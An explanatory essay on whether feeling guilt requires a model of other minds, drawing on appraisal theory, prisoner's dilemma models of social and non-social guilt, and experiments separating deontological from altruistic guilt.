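# Social and non-social guilt: whether feeling guilty requires a model of other minds, and what that capacity costs

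## Guilt, theory of mind and the prisoner's dilemma

Guilt is an unpleasant emotion about a particular act that a person thinks is wrong, and it tends to prompt repair, confession or self-punishment. Psychologists usually class it as a social emotion, one that depends in some way on other people, unlike emotions such as fear, which seem to need only an awareness of one's own state. Researchers disagree about how far guilt depends on other people and which facts about them matter.

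Nora and Ben are neighbours who have agreed to water each other's gardens when one of them is away. On Ben's first weekend away, Nora stays in with a book and doesn't water his garden. Afterwards she feels bad because she didn't do what she had agreed to do. Her feeling has little to do with Ben. She would feel just as bad if rain had saved the garden or Ben had forgotten the agreement, since she would still have broken it.

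In the second telling, Nora stays in with the same book and again feels bad, but this time because she imagines Ben coming home, seeing that she did not bother, and feeling betrayed because he had counted on her. If it turned out that Ben had forgotten the arrangement, most of this feeling would go, because she would no longer think he felt betrayed. In both tellings she may well apologise and turn up the next time, so Ben could not tell from her behaviour which kind of guilt she felt.

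Does the first Nora have everything that guilt requires, or does guilt always require some understanding of another person's mind? In clinical psychology, *A cognitive model of moral and nonmoral self-criticism* (Zaccari and Mancini, 2026) describes a similar pair, distinguishing deontological guilt, over a broken norm with no victim, from altruistic guilt, over harm to someone else. But the paper treats both as guilt, and naming them doesn't show what a person needs in order to feel each one.

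Whether guilt requires a model of other minds matters for its evolution because keeping track of other minds takes effort. If guilt requires such a model, it could have evolved only in creatures able to maintain one; otherwise, it might have evolved in much simpler creatures. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) model this effort as a loss of payoff. Agents with social guilt give up some payoff to observe or signal guilt, while agents with non-social guilt attend only to their own wrongdoing, avoid that loss, and are easier to exploit. One of the researchers' aims is to build software agents that judge and correct their own conduct, and anyone designing such an agent must likewise decide whether a record of broken rules is enough or the agent must also follow what its partners think and feel.

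### Guilt and its neighbours

The standard distinction is that guilt is about an act and shame is about the whole person. In an example that Cimpeanu and colleagues take from the philosopher Richard Joyce, one feels guilt for having told a lie and shame for being a liar. Nora feels guilty if she thinks that she left Ben's tomatoes to dry out, and ashamed if she thinks that she is someone nobody can rely on. Guilt tends to lead to repair, and shame to hiding. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* gives the plausible explanation that people see a specific act as something they can control and correct, but see a flaw in themselves as fixed.

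Regret is the wish that one had chosen otherwise, and it doesn't require wrongdoing. If Nora buys a cheap hose and it splits, she regrets the purchase without feeling guilty. Guilt normally includes regret, along with thoughts about how to undo the deed. Embarrassment is briefer and milder. *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride* (Singh and Bhushan, 2025), a review of 23 experiments, traces it to small social infractions, such as tripping over the watering can in front of Ben's guests.

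In one of those experiments, sixteen people imagined committing a moral or a social transgression, with or without an audience, and rated how they would feel. Moral transgressions produced mainly guilt, and adding an audience slightly raised shame and embarrassment but did not change guilt. Social transgressions produced mostly embarrassment, and the audience made a marked difference. The sample was small and the misdeeds were only imagined, but the results fit the ordinary idea that a person can feel guilty while alone. They do not distinguish between the two Noras, however, because the second Nora is also alone and can consider Ben's point of view without him there.

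People do not always separate their feelings along these lines. Another study in the same review surveyed 720 people whom the police had caught drink-driving, and a statistical analysis of their answers grouped shame and guilt into a single factor. In *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018) propose a different distinction, in which shame goes with seeing oneself as inadequate and guilt with seeing oneself as harmful and responsible. By their criteria, Nora could easily feel both at once or move from one to the other. The contrast between act and self is probably best treated as a convention for using the words. It is useful here because it ties guilt to something an agent has done, which even a very simple agent could record.

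### Theory of mind and orders of belief

The second Nora uses a theory of mind, the capacity to represent what another agent believes, wants, intends or feels. This capacity is also called "mind-reading" or "mentalizing".

The best-known test for this capacity uses a false belief. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Another doll then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished where the marble is from where Sally thinks it is, while one who answers "in the box" has reported where it is. The belief has to be false because, if it were true, the child could answer correctly just by knowing where the marble was, without considering what Sally believes.

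Ben, on the train home, is in Sally's position. He believes that someone has watered his garden, but Nora knows that nobody has. To feel bad about his misplaced trust, she has to hold both his belief and the truth in mind at once.

Beliefs about beliefs can nest, and the depth of nesting is called the order of the belief. A first-order belief is about the world: the tomatoes are dry. A second-order belief is about someone else's first-order belief: Nora believes that Ben believes the tomatoes are fine. If Nora believes that Ben believes that she remembered the agreement, her belief is third-order. (Psychologists who run false-belief tests often count one lower, and call Sally's a first-order task.)

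The versions of Nora's guilt require different orders of belief. Guilt over the broken agreement seems to need only first-order beliefs about what she agreed to and what she did, though some philosophers would deny that these are enough for guilt. Guilt over the dead tomatoes also needs only first-order beliefs, including one about how things turned out for Ben. Guilt over Ben's disappointment needs a second-order belief, because he can be disappointed only if he expected something. Guilt over Ben's sense of betrayal requires still more. He will feel betrayed if he thinks that Nora remembered and stayed in anyway, so to understand this she needs a belief about his belief about her own mind.

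Guilt may involve another person without involving that person's mind. Someone who feels guilty about a ruined tomato crop may have thought about the owner's loss without considering what the owner thinks. Zaccari and Mancini's altruistic guilt could occur with or without thoughts about the other person's mind.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Nora and Ben's arrangement also has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, the game that theorists most often use to study cooperation. Suppose that watering takes 1 unit of payoff from whoever does it and gives 2 units to the garden's owner. Each chooses to cooperate (water) or defect (stay in) without knowing what the other will do.

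| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora cooperates** | Nora 1, Ben 1 | Nora −1, Ben 2 |
| **Nora defects** | Nora 2, Ben −1 | Nora 0, Ben 0 |

The four payoffs are conventionally called the temptation to defect (T = 2), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 1), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 0) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (S = −1). Cimpeanu and colleagues use the same values to illustrate their model.

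If Ben waters, Nora gets 2 by staying in and 1 by watering. If Ben stays in, she gets 0 by staying in and −1 by watering. Whatever he does, she gets one unit more by defecting, and the same holds for him. So both defect and get 0, when both could have had 1 by watering. In a one-shot game, which the players play only once, the payoffs give neither of them a reason to cooperate.

In the repeated game the same two players meet for, say, ten rounds. Repetition helps only if later moves depend on earlier ones. A player who always defects against one who always cooperates still collects 20 units over ten rounds and leaves the other with −10. Suppose instead that Ben waters in the first round and then copies Nora's previous move each round, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. If Nora always defects, she gets 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If she always cooperates, she gets 10 in total.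 Theorists usually add the condition that twice R must exceed T plus S, which holds here (2 against 1). Otherwise the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

Two perfectly rational players who knew that the tenth round was the last would defect in it. They would then defect in the ninth as well, since cooperating there could not secure cooperation in the tenth, and so on back to the first. Evolutionary models leave this reasoning out because their agents do not reason. Each agent plays a strategy and adds up its payoffs. Now and then it compares its score with another agent's and may copy that agent's strategy, with a probability that rises the further ahead the other is. At the setting that Cimpeanu and colleagues use, an agent copies about 73 per cent of the time when it is one unit behind, 50 per cent when the scores are equal, and about 27 per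 cent when it is one unit ahead. Occasionally an agent switches to a random strategy, which can introduce new strategies or bring back ones that had disappeared.

Successful strategies therefore spread, even when their spread leaves everyone worse off. In a large population playing the one-shot game, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors average exactly one unit more than cooperators, whatever the number of each. Both meet the same mix of partners, but only cooperators give up a unit to help. Agents keep copying defectors until almost no cooperators are left. By then nearly everyone earns 0, and nobody has a more successful neighbour to copy.

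### Why would guilt persist?

Guilt can make an agent cooperate, but an agent that feels it earns less than a guiltless defector. Suppose that an agent loses an amount γ, the guilt cost, each time it defects, because it has to relieve its guilt through self-punishment or apology. Defecting then earns 2 − γ against a cooperator and −γ against a defector, so if γ is greater than 1, the agent does better by cooperating in either case. However, if guilt makes the agent cooperate, it earns one unit less than a guiltless defector would against the same partner. If it defects despite its guilt, it earns γ less. Agents therefore copy their guiltless neighbours, and guilt dies out. The evolutionary puzzle is why guilt has persisted even though it hurts and lowers its bearer's payoff.

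In *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, Deem and Ramsey (2016) find guilt puzzling because it brings suffering and an urge to confess, whereas fear and disgust plainly protect the individual who feels them. They cite evidence from the courts. In mock trials, jurors are more likely to believe a defendant committed the crime if he displays guilt, although the same display after a conviction tends to lighten the sentence. Psychopaths, whose capacity for guilt is weak or missing, are more successful than other prisoners at obtaining conditional release, even though psychopathy predicts reoffending. Deem and Ramsey accept that courts are recent and a poor stand-in for the conditions in which guilt evolved, but norms and their violation are far older.

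The biologist Robert Trivers proposed an answer in 1971, in his work on reciprocal altruism, the exchange of favours over time. Cimpeanu and colleagues summarise it as the idea that guilt makes defection less attractive. Trivers himself put much of his emphasis on what happens after the offence, when guilt moves the cheat to make amends and so saves a valuable relationship. The numbers above show how this could benefit the cheat. Suppose Nora defects once against a tit-for-tat Ben, feels guilty, and cooperates from then on. She gets 2 in the first round, −1 in the second while Ben retaliates, and 1 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 9. If she had kept defecting, she would have got 2. Guilt that makes her cooperate again after one defection therefore leaves her better off as long as the guilt itself subtracts less than 7 from her total.

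This works only for partners who meet again and respond to each other's conduct. The economist Robert Frank proposed that guilt can also help earlier, when people choose whom to deal with. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he observed that a blush may give away a lie, but that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in ventures that require trust. Someone whose guilt visibly rules out cheating can make promises that others believe, and so can enter profitable arrangements that are closed to known cheats. In *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), a review of Frank's later book, Collins explains that guilt also counteracts impatience. Cheating brings an immediate gain but damages one's prospects later, so an emotion that hurts now can restrain a person who gives the future too little weight. Collins doubts that guilt is as hard to fake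 as Frank's argument requires, since many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy.

Deem and Ramsey have a different objection to Frank's account. It explains why being prone to guilt might benefit a person, but not why selection favoured such an elaborate emotion, which appears late in childhood, even though older emotions already supported cooperation. Fear of Ben's anger might have got Nora out of her chair just as well. Nor does the account explain why people confess and punish themselves for offences nobody has noticed. Deem and Ramsey therefore leave open the possibility that guilt spread because groups of guilt-prone individuals outdid other groups, even if guilt put those individuals at some disadvantage. They argue that if guilt evolved before the ability to keep track of reputations, the individual benefits Frank describes were not yet available, and selection between groups becomes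 the more likely explanation.

There is little evidence about when guilt evolved. Subordinate male macaques that have mated while the dominant male was away behave submissively when he returns. Some primatologists interpret this as a forerunner of guilt, others as fear of punishment.

In later work, Ramsey and Deem pointed out that expressing guilt would have done an individual little good in a community that ignored or exploited it. *An evolutionary account of guilt*, a reply to them, concludes from this that a satisfactory theory must also explain why people forgave wrongdoers who expressed guilt.

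## What makes an emotion social

Most psychologists list guilt as a social emotion, but they disagree about what "social" means. Some mean that a guilty person must be thinking about what someone else thinks or feels, so by their definition guilt requires theory of mind. Others mean only that guilt arises in dealings between people, or that it concerns matters such as promises and fairness, which would mean nothing to a creature that lived alone. Under these looser definitions, an agent without theory of mind might still have a social emotion.

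### Four criteria

The most demanding criterion comes from Burnett and Blakemore (2009), who study how emotion develops in adolescence. In *Functional connectivity during a social emotion task in adolescents and in adults*, they hold that social emotions such as guilt and embarrassment require a person to represent another's mental states, whereas basic emotions such as fear and disgust do not. They had people read sentences about both kinds of emotion in a brain scanner. One guilt sentence was "You laughed when your friend told you she was feeling upset". One fear sentence described a growling dog trying to bite the reader and a friend. They included a second person in every sentence so that the two sets would differ in whether the reader had to consider that person's mind, but not in whether someone else was present.

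*Pubertal development of the understanding of social emotions* (Burnett, Thompson and colleagues, 2011) states that to feel embarrassed, you must believe that someone else thinks your actions are foolish, which is a second-order belief. *The Development of Adolescent Social Cognition*, a review of the same line of research, similarly describes guilt as what people feel when they become aware that someone is suffering because of what they did.

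The experiments do not test these definitions. Burnett and Blakemore designed their two sets of sentences to differ as much as possible in the need for mentalizing, so they had little reason to include a case like a promise that everyone else had forgotten. The scans did show closer coupling among brain regions involved in mentalizing during the social sentences, but that result concerns guilt towards an upset friend, and other guilt may work differently.

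According to Hareli and Parkinson's *What's Social About Social Emotions?*, the psychologist Mark Leary has used a looser criterion, counting an emotion as social if it arises from a real, imagined, anticipated or remembered encounter with other people. Hareli and Parkinson object that this does not reliably separate social emotions from the rest, since other people can make us feel almost anything. Leary's *Emotional responses to interpersonal rejection* (2015) is more specific about guilt, listing it among seven emotions that often arise when people sense that others value them little or may stop valuing them. He had earlier suggested, in *Motivational and emotional aspects of the self* (2007), that guilt and the other self-conscious emotions protect people's social well-being. The 2015 account is closer to Burnett and Blakemore's view than the encounter criterion is, because how much someone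 values us is a fact about that person's mind.

In 1987 the developmental psychologists Karen Barrett and Joseph Campos proposed four criteria for social emotions. The object of a social emotion matters because of social communication or a person's goals, rather than because humans innately detect it as relevant to survival. People acquire these goals through socialisation. The person's appraisal of the situation includes other people as well as the self. The emotion also has no characteristic facial expression. They did not expect every emotion to fit neatly into one class, and gave affection as an example that fits more than one.

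Guilt over a broken agreement fits these criteria fairly well. People have to learn to care about keeping agreements, and Eickers, in *Are All Emotions Social?*, notes that the philosopher Paul Griffiths thought guilt had no facial expression of its own. Only the criterion about appraisal mentions other people. Nora's appraisal could include Ben as the man whose garden it was without including anything he thinks.

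Hareli and Parkinson define a social concern as one that matters only because people live with others, such as status or attachment. Safety is not a social concern, because a flood can threaten it just as an enemy can. A social appraisal is a judgement, conscious or not, that an event bears on a social concern. Judging that someone has divided a cake unfairly is a social appraisal, because it involves comparing people's shares against a standard. Noticing that something is new doesn't count as one, even if the new thing is a person. Hareli and Parkinson call an emotion social if it would not be that emotion without a social appraisal.

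### Which emotions qualify?

To find out which emotions meet their criterion, Hareli and Parkinson reviewed nine works of appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people judge their situations. The works covered over 60 emotions and over 80 appraisals. They kept the 21 emotion labels that at least two works discussed, and classed 23 of the appraisals as social. Some of these concern the involvement of oneself or another person, such as blame, intention and effects on someone else. Others concern social or moral standards, such as fairness, legitimacy and what a person deserves. They then counted, for each emotion, how many of the works discussing it linked it to at least one social appraisal.

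Every work that discussed anger, envy, jealousy or gratitude gave the emotion a social appraisal. Seven of the eight works that discussed guilt did the same, which puts guilt in the 70 to 100 per cent band with shame, pity and pride. The band for fear, disgust and joy was 13 to 33 per cent, although the table of results lists joy at 38 per cent.

The one exception for guilt was Ira Roseman's theory, which refers to causes where other theories refer to blame or responsibility. Hareli and Parkinson counted a judgement about causes as social only if it mentioned another person, because someone can cause something without involving any norm. The thought "I did this" could therefore count as social or non-social depending on whether a theorist described it in terms of responsibility or cause.

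Hareli and Parkinson count both "I am to blame" and "that was wrong" as social appraisals, so the seven works out of eight that include a social appraisal for guilt do not necessarily portray guilty people as thinking about others. In two of the seven, one by Scherer and one by Smith and Ellsworth, the only social element they record for guilt is social or moral standards.

Hareli and Parkinson acknowledge several limits. Theorists did not always make clear whether an appraisal was social, and they may have missed some appraisals. The links between appraisals and emotions are probabilistic, since people sometimes report an emotion without its usual appraisal. Most of the research relied on people's reports of their own feelings, which may partly reflect the meanings of words. Schadenfreude, for instance, may simply be pleasure that we call by another name when someone else's misfortune causes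 it. The results also depend on how Hareli and Parkinson decided which appraisals were social.

This last limit is the most serious one for guilt. Anyone who denied that responsibility and moral standards are inherently social would get a much lower figure from the same works. The works were also not fully independent, since Frijda contributed to two of them and Ellsworth and Smith wrote another two. The review is good evidence that theorists connect guilt with blame and norms, but it does not measure how often guilty people think about anyone else.

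### Social, but without a model of other minds

Under Hareli and Parkinson's definition, the social element can come from other people's thoughts, feelings or actions, or from a more general consideration of norms and conventions. They say that, unlike earlier writers, they do not assume a social emotion must refer directly to another person. Nora can therefore have a social emotion just by judging that she broke an agreement and that people ought to keep agreements, without considering Ben's state of mind. So the inference from "guilt is a social emotion" to "guilt needs theory of mind" holds under Burnett and colleagues' definition but not under Hareli and Parkinson's.

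Hareli and Parkinson think people become able to judge responsibility and intention through social processes, which include using theory of mind and learning norms. But this claim is about how people acquire the ability. They might not need theory of mind each time they use it, just as someone who needed a teacher to learn arithmetic can still do sums alone. It would take a further argument to show that the idea of having done wrong itself refers to other minds.

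The evolutionary work on guilt treats the two definitions as one. Cimpeanu and colleagues (2023) write that social guilt, like social emotions in general, depends on awareness of others' thoughts, feelings or actions, and they cite both Hareli and Parkinson and a paper from Burnett's group for this. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) repeats the sentence. The wording is close to Hareli and Parkinson's but leaves out norms. It also differs from Burnett's criterion, because an agent can be aware of an action, such as a partner's defection, without representing anything in the partner's mind.

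Leaving norms out of the definition of a social emotion changes what counts as non-social. In the 2025 paper, Cimpeanu and colleagues describe non-social guilt as an internal mechanism in which an agent suffers for having done something bad to another, with no awareness of the other's emotional state. In their model, social guilt is guilt that an agent feels only if its partner is also repentant. If "bad" means that the act broke a norm, Hareli and Parkinson would call non-social guilt a social emotion too.

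None of this affects the model's mathematics, which depends on what each agent responds to and what is deducted from its payoff, but it does affect what one can conclude about people. The model only makes one agent's guilt conditional on another's, and doesn't specify how the agent finds out about the other's guilt. Social guilt could therefore succeed in the model without demonstrating the value of theory of mind, though a reader who took "social" in Burnett's sense might conclude otherwise.

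### Four test cases

The criteria lead to different verdicts in particular cases. The weather example comes from Hareli and Parkinson, and the other verdicts in the table are mostly inferences from the definitions.

| Is it social? | Burnett and colleagues | Leary's encounters | Barrett and Campos | Hareli and Parkinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a mugger | No | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| Anger at the weather | No | No | Mostly no | Yes, if the weather seems unfair |
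| Embarrassment when alone | Only with an imagined observer | Only with an imagined or remembered encounter | Mostly yes | Yes, if a norm is involved |
| Guilt over a broken agreement | Only with thoughts about the other's mind | Only with an imagined or remembered encounter | Mostly yes | Yes |

A mugging victim may think hard about what the mugger intends to do, but Hareli and Parkinson still class the victim's fear as non-social because the victim is concerned with safety. They allow that someone may detect a threat to safety by judging that another person is deliberately hostile, which looks like a social appraisal. They suggest testing statistically whether the appraisal still predicts the emotion after controlling for the physical threat. Burnett and colleagues would also call fear basic, since fear as such doesn't require thinking about anyone's mind. But this victim is thinking about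 the mugger's mind, so theory of mind can play a part in an emotion that is non-social under both definitions.

Anger divides the two definitions more sharply. Burnett and colleagues used anger and fear as basic emotions in their study of puberty, while Hareli and Parkinson found a social appraisal for anger in every work that discussed it. They say that a person angry at the weather is judging it to be unfair, and so applying a social appraisal to something that is not social. That is plausible for some people, but the same reasoning could explain away any counterexample. Parkinson's own studies found people who reported anger while holding nobody else responsible and apparently not treating its object as an agent. Hareli and Parkinson concede that either those reports were inaccurate or anger is not a social emotion by their criteria, unless psychologists need to redraw the category itself.

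Eickers gives the example of people who would be embarrassed to swim nude even if their privacy were guaranteed. Such a swimmer knows that nobody is there, so she does not believe that anyone thinks her foolish. She may be imagining an onlooker, which would make her case fit the strict definition, or she may have absorbed a rule about nakedness and be reacting to her own breach of it. Hareli and Parkinson's definition covers both possibilities, so it cannot help decide between them.

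Nora's guilt over the broken agreement raises the same difficulty. On the strict definition, either she is really imagining Ben's feelings or what she feels is not guilt. Denying that she feels guilt is awkward because clinical psychologists recognise guilt with no victim, and insisting that she must be imagining Ben's feelings assumes the point at issue.

Part of the problem is that these writers classify whole kinds of emotion, while the test cases are single episodes. Hareli and Parkinson themselves ask whether to judge episodes instead. That seems better for guilt, because one episode may involve much thought about another person's mind and another may involve none.

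### Are all emotions social?

In the earlier *Emotions are Social*, Parkinson defends a much broader view, that emotions in general are often best understood as social phenomena and that many of them are ways of communicating with other people. He cites an analysis of 600 written descriptions of anger, fear, happiness, love and sadness, more than three quarters of which had the writer's relationships with other people as a central concern. He also describes how an airline taught its flight attendants to think of the cabin as their living room and the passengers as guests. One attendant explained that she pictured a rude passenger as a frightened child and then did not get angry, so her employer's training had changed what she felt as well as what she showed.

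The 600 descriptions show what people's emotions are usually about. They do not show that an emotion needs other people, since the descriptions without a central relationship were still descriptions of anger, fear and the other emotions. Parkinson himself distinguished emotions such as anger and shame, whose appraisals he thought inherently social, from emotions such as guilt, which he thought only often relate to other people. Twelve years later, he and Hareli counted guilt as social, probably because their criterion covers responsibility and norms. If so, the classification of guilt again depends on whether responsibility and norms count as social in themselves.

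The blog post *What makes a social emotion?* makes a related proposal that sociality is an extra layer of regulation on top of ordinary emotions. Two or more people track how close they are and how power is divided between them, and they use emotional expressions to correct one another when someone departs from what the relationship leads them to expect. The regulation belongs to them jointly. On this view, Nora's guilt would seem to become social when she shows it and Ben responds, whatever prompted it.

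Eickers accepts much of Parkinson's case but not the conclusion that every emotion is a social emotion. Even disgust at rotten food depends partly on culture: Icelanders eat putrefied fish that people elsewhere may find revolting. It is still useful to distinguish disgust at food from disgust at someone's conduct, because only the second is ultimately directed at something social. Eickers therefore proposes a pluralist account, in which no single criterion covers every emotion that people have reason to call social. Emotions may qualify by different criteria or combinations of them, such as having a social function or involving awareness of how others see oneself.

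Using "social" this way is reasonable, but it makes the word less informative. Calling guilt social doesn't specify in what respect it is social, and only some of the possibilities involve theory of mind.

### Five inputs to guilt

A more useful question is what information a given case of guilt depends on. An agent could use any of the following, separately or together.

| Input to guilt | What Nora might go by | Does she need a model of Ben's mind? |
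|---|---|---|
| Her own act | She agreed to water the garden and stayed in | No |
| The other's outcome | Ben's tomatoes are dead | No |
| The other's display | Ben scowls, or looks guilty about a lapse of his own | Not to react to it, but she does to work out what he feels |
| The other's beliefs | Ben expected to find the garden watered | Yes, a second-order belief |
| The other's beliefs about her | Ben thinks that she remembered and stayed in anyway | Yes, a third-order belief in this case |

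Norms are not on the list because they are the standard by which an agent judges the information, and an agent can hold a standard without modelling anybody. Feelings are not listed separately because Nora has no direct access to Ben's. She has to infer them from what happened to him, how he looks or what he was expecting, and that inference uses theory of mind even if her only evidence is a dead tomato plant.

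In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, social guilt depends on the partner's guilt as well as the agent's own act. The agent might see the partner display guilt or might have to infer it.

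## The argument that guilt requires a model of other minds

Nora doesn't need a model of Ben's mind to know that she broke the agreement and that his tomatoes died. Someone who thinks guilt always involves theory of mind could reply that knowing these facts isn't enough for guilt, since a moisture sensor with a calendar could record both. To feel guilty, Nora has to understand that she did something wrong, and perhaps she can understand that only by thinking about the person she wronged.

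In full, the argument runs:

1. Guilt is about having wronged someone.
2. To grasp that one has wronged someone is to grasp how the act affects that person, or why that person would resent it.
3. Grasping either of these things means representing the other person's mind.
4. Therefore, guilt requires theory of mind.

The conclusion follows if we also assume that people who feel guilty understand what their guilt is about. The premises come from writers with different purposes, and some of the best evidence for one part of the argument counts against another.

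### Does guilt need a victim?

The psychologists Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton made the best-known case that guilt concerns other people. In a 1994 review, they argued that guilt arises mainly between people, and most strongly in relationships where each person expects the other to care. Part of their evidence came from people who had not returned someone's love. Meriste recounts in *The Emotion of Guilt* (2025) that many of these people had done little or nothing to encourage the admirer and thought themselves innocent, but felt guilty anyway. Baumeister and his colleagues concluded that people can feel guilty for hurting someone even when they think they did nothing wrong.

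This supports only half of the claim that guilt is about having wronged someone, because it ties guilt to another person but less closely to wrongdoing. Many philosophers instead define guilt by perceived wrongdoing and leave open whether there is a victim. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols keep both elements. In their account, a guilty person thinks that someone they care about has come to harm and that they are responsible for it. Mancini and Gangemi (2021) criticise this account in *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings*. The argument needs something like Prinz and Nichols's account, but a case of guilt that lacks either element would refute it.

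Suppose a man vows to run every morning, tells nobody, and gives up after a week. Some writers cite guilt over skipped exercise as evidence that guilt need not be about a moral wrong. Meriste thinks such guilt usually is about a moral wrong, because the man has broken a promise to himself. One could object that he released himself from the promise when he decided to stay in bed. Meriste compares his case to that of someone who promises a heartbroken friend to stop her drinking too much at a party. Once drunk, the friend says it doesn't matter this time, and the next day she wishes someone had stopped her. Her drunken consent did not cancel the promise, because she had asked for the promise with that moment in mind.

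If Meriste is right, the man with the vow has wronged someone: himself. His case is then no longer a counterexample to the premise, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because the only mind he has to think about is his own, and theory of mind concerns other agents.

Guilt over a desecrated object has no obvious victim. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked people about a woman who cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. Mancini and Gangemi use another of Haidt's stories, in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people judge the act wrong, and Mancini and Gangemi suppose that most would also feel guilty in the siblings' place. That is plausible, but Haidt asked people to judge somebody else, and the siblings in the story show no sign of guilt.

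Mancini and Gangemi's religious examples are less convincing. They describe eating the forbidden fruit in Eden as pure disobedience that harmed no one, and point out that the first three of the Ten Commandments govern conduct towards God, not other people. But believers think God has a mind and takes offence, so a defender of the argument can count God as the victim. The secular principle that people should not tamper with nature is a better counterexample, because nature has no mind to offend.

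Survivor guilt raises a different problem for the argument. Some survivors of disasters feel guilty because they ignored cries for help, did not share the fate of people they loved, or are glad to be alive. Meriste accepts that they may all think they did something wrong. Others feel guilty simply because they lived when people who deserved it just as much did not. The sole survivor of a plane crash, for example, has not wronged the other passengers. A defender of the argument can say that she must irrationally believe she has, or that what she feels is not guilt. Meriste resists both replies, since some people report feeling guilty and also say that they did nothing wrong. The second reply is at least consistent, though. If guilt is by definition about an act that one thinks wrong, then the survivor feels something closely related to guilt, and her case is not a counterexample.

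Even if a survivor's feeling counts as guilt, it may involve other minds. According to Meriste, the philosopher David Velleman ties ordinary guilt to a loss of trust and survivor guilt to other people's angry or envious resentment. A survivor who worries about such resentment is thinking about what others feel. Meriste instead traces survivor guilt to the injustice of the outcome, which the survivor can recognize just by comparing what happened to her with what happened to everyone else.

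### Guilt about rules and guilt about people

Mancini and Gangemi think guilt has no single structure because deontological guilt, over breaking a norm, and altruistic guilt, over failing someone, are separate emotions. Deontological guilt requires an internalised norm, one that a person cares about keeping for its own sake and not, for instance, to protect their reputation. Altruistic guilt depends on caring about the other person's good for its own sake. Someone who keeps a wallet they found may dwell on the owner's difficulties, the rule against stealing, or both. The two kinds usually occur together in everyday life, but Mancini and Gangemi hold that each can occur alone. They connect altruistic guilt with empathy and theory of mind, and deontological guilt with disgust.

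If they are right, at most one kind of guilt is about a victim. Much of the experimental support comes from Mancini and his collaborators. In *Eliciting guilty feeling* (2011), Barbara Basile and Mancini used two procedures to evoke the two kinds separately, with anger and sadness as comparison emotions. One procedure paired sad faces with thoughts about having left someone alone, and angry or contemptuous faces with thoughts such as "How could I have done that!"

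In other experiments, participants considered the trolley problem after such an induction. In this problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Participants induced to feel deontological guilt tended to leave the lever alone, while those induced to feel altruistic guilt tended to pull it. Those who left it alone reported thoughts like "Who am I to decide who lives and who dies?" Imagining a judge or police officer nearby also made people less willing to pull the lever, while imagining themselves close to the five people in danger made them more willing.

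The evidence about washing is more mixed. Several teams failed to repeat a well-known finding that guilty people want to clean themselves. Mancini and Gangemi suggest that only deontological guilt has this effect and that the earlier experiments didn't induce a specific kind of guilt. Two studies support them, including one in which Ottaviani, Collazzoni and colleagues randomly assigned 31 people to an altruistic induction and 30 to a deontological one before a cleaning task. Only the deontological group washed more carefully. This doesn't establish why the other teams failed, because nobody knows which kind of guilt their participants felt.

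Brain scans also provide some evidence. In *Deontological and altruistic guilt*, Mancini (2011) reported that the insula, a region associated with disgust, responded selectively to deontological guilt. Altruistic guilt activated medial prefrontal areas that earlier researchers had linked to mind-reading. Mancini and Gangemi advise caution because those areas do many other things.

The most informative experiment on this question is reported in *Deontological Guilt Differentially Affects Moral Behaviour* (Panasiti, Mancini and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and twenty without it played a card game online. In each round, the participant saw whether the other player had drawn the winning card and then reported the result, truthfully or not. A lie could win money for the participant or for the other player, who was really a computer program. In the altruistic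 condition, participants who made the other player lose saw a sad face and the words "You made the other person lose, poor person". In the deontological condition, participants who lied saw a face that mixed anger with disgust, and the words "You lied, how could you!?"

With the sad faces, both groups told fewer lies for their own gain and more lies that benefited the other player. This is good evidence that concern for a person and concern for a rule are separable, because participants became more willing to break the rule against lying when the lie helped someone. The angry faces had no comparable overall effect. Panasiti and colleagues also report that participants who felt more deontological guilt told fewer selfish lies if they did not have OCD and more if they did. However, they print the same negative coefficient for both groups, so one of the two must be an error.

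The two inductions did not separate the emotions cleanly, since the sad faces raised people's ratings of both deontological and altruistic guilt. More seriously, participants in the deontological condition saw no suffering victim but still faced an angry accuser. The angry faces in Basile and Mancini's work and the imagined police officer beside the lever are accusers too. The experiments therefore support a distinction between guilt about rules and guilt about people who suffer, but they do not show that guilt about rules can occur without a model of other minds. Testing that would require inducing it without a reproachful face.

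### Harm and resentment

According to the argument, a person can grasp a wrong through its effect on the victim or through the victim's resentment, and both require theory of mind. Only grasping it through resentment clearly does. Nora can't expect Ben to resent what she did without thinking about his attitude to her, but she may only need to look at the tomatoes to see that she harmed him.

Many harms do consist of suffering, so a person who thinks about such a harm is thinking about a feeling. Mancini and Gangemi say that the typical thought in altruistic guilt is of how much one has made a friend suffer. But they also describe a psychiatrist whose dying grandmother lay in a coma. The psychiatrist went to tell a patient that she could not see him that day, and her grandmother died before she returned. She felt guilty for not having stayed to hold her grandmother's hand. She may have imagined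 that her grandmother somehow felt alone, but she could equally have felt guilty while believing that her grandmother could no longer feel anything.

A defender of the argument could therefore drop harm and rely on resentment alone. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard argues that to think an act wrong is, roughly, to think it makes sense for the agent to feel guilty and for other people to be angry. Stephen Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that having a moral obligation means being answerable to others who have the authority to demand that one meet it. On his account, a person who feels guilty accepts that blame would be justified and that someone has the standing to blame. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that people who feel guilty judge themselves from the perspective of a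 "we" to which they belong, which may be a pair of partners or a whole group.

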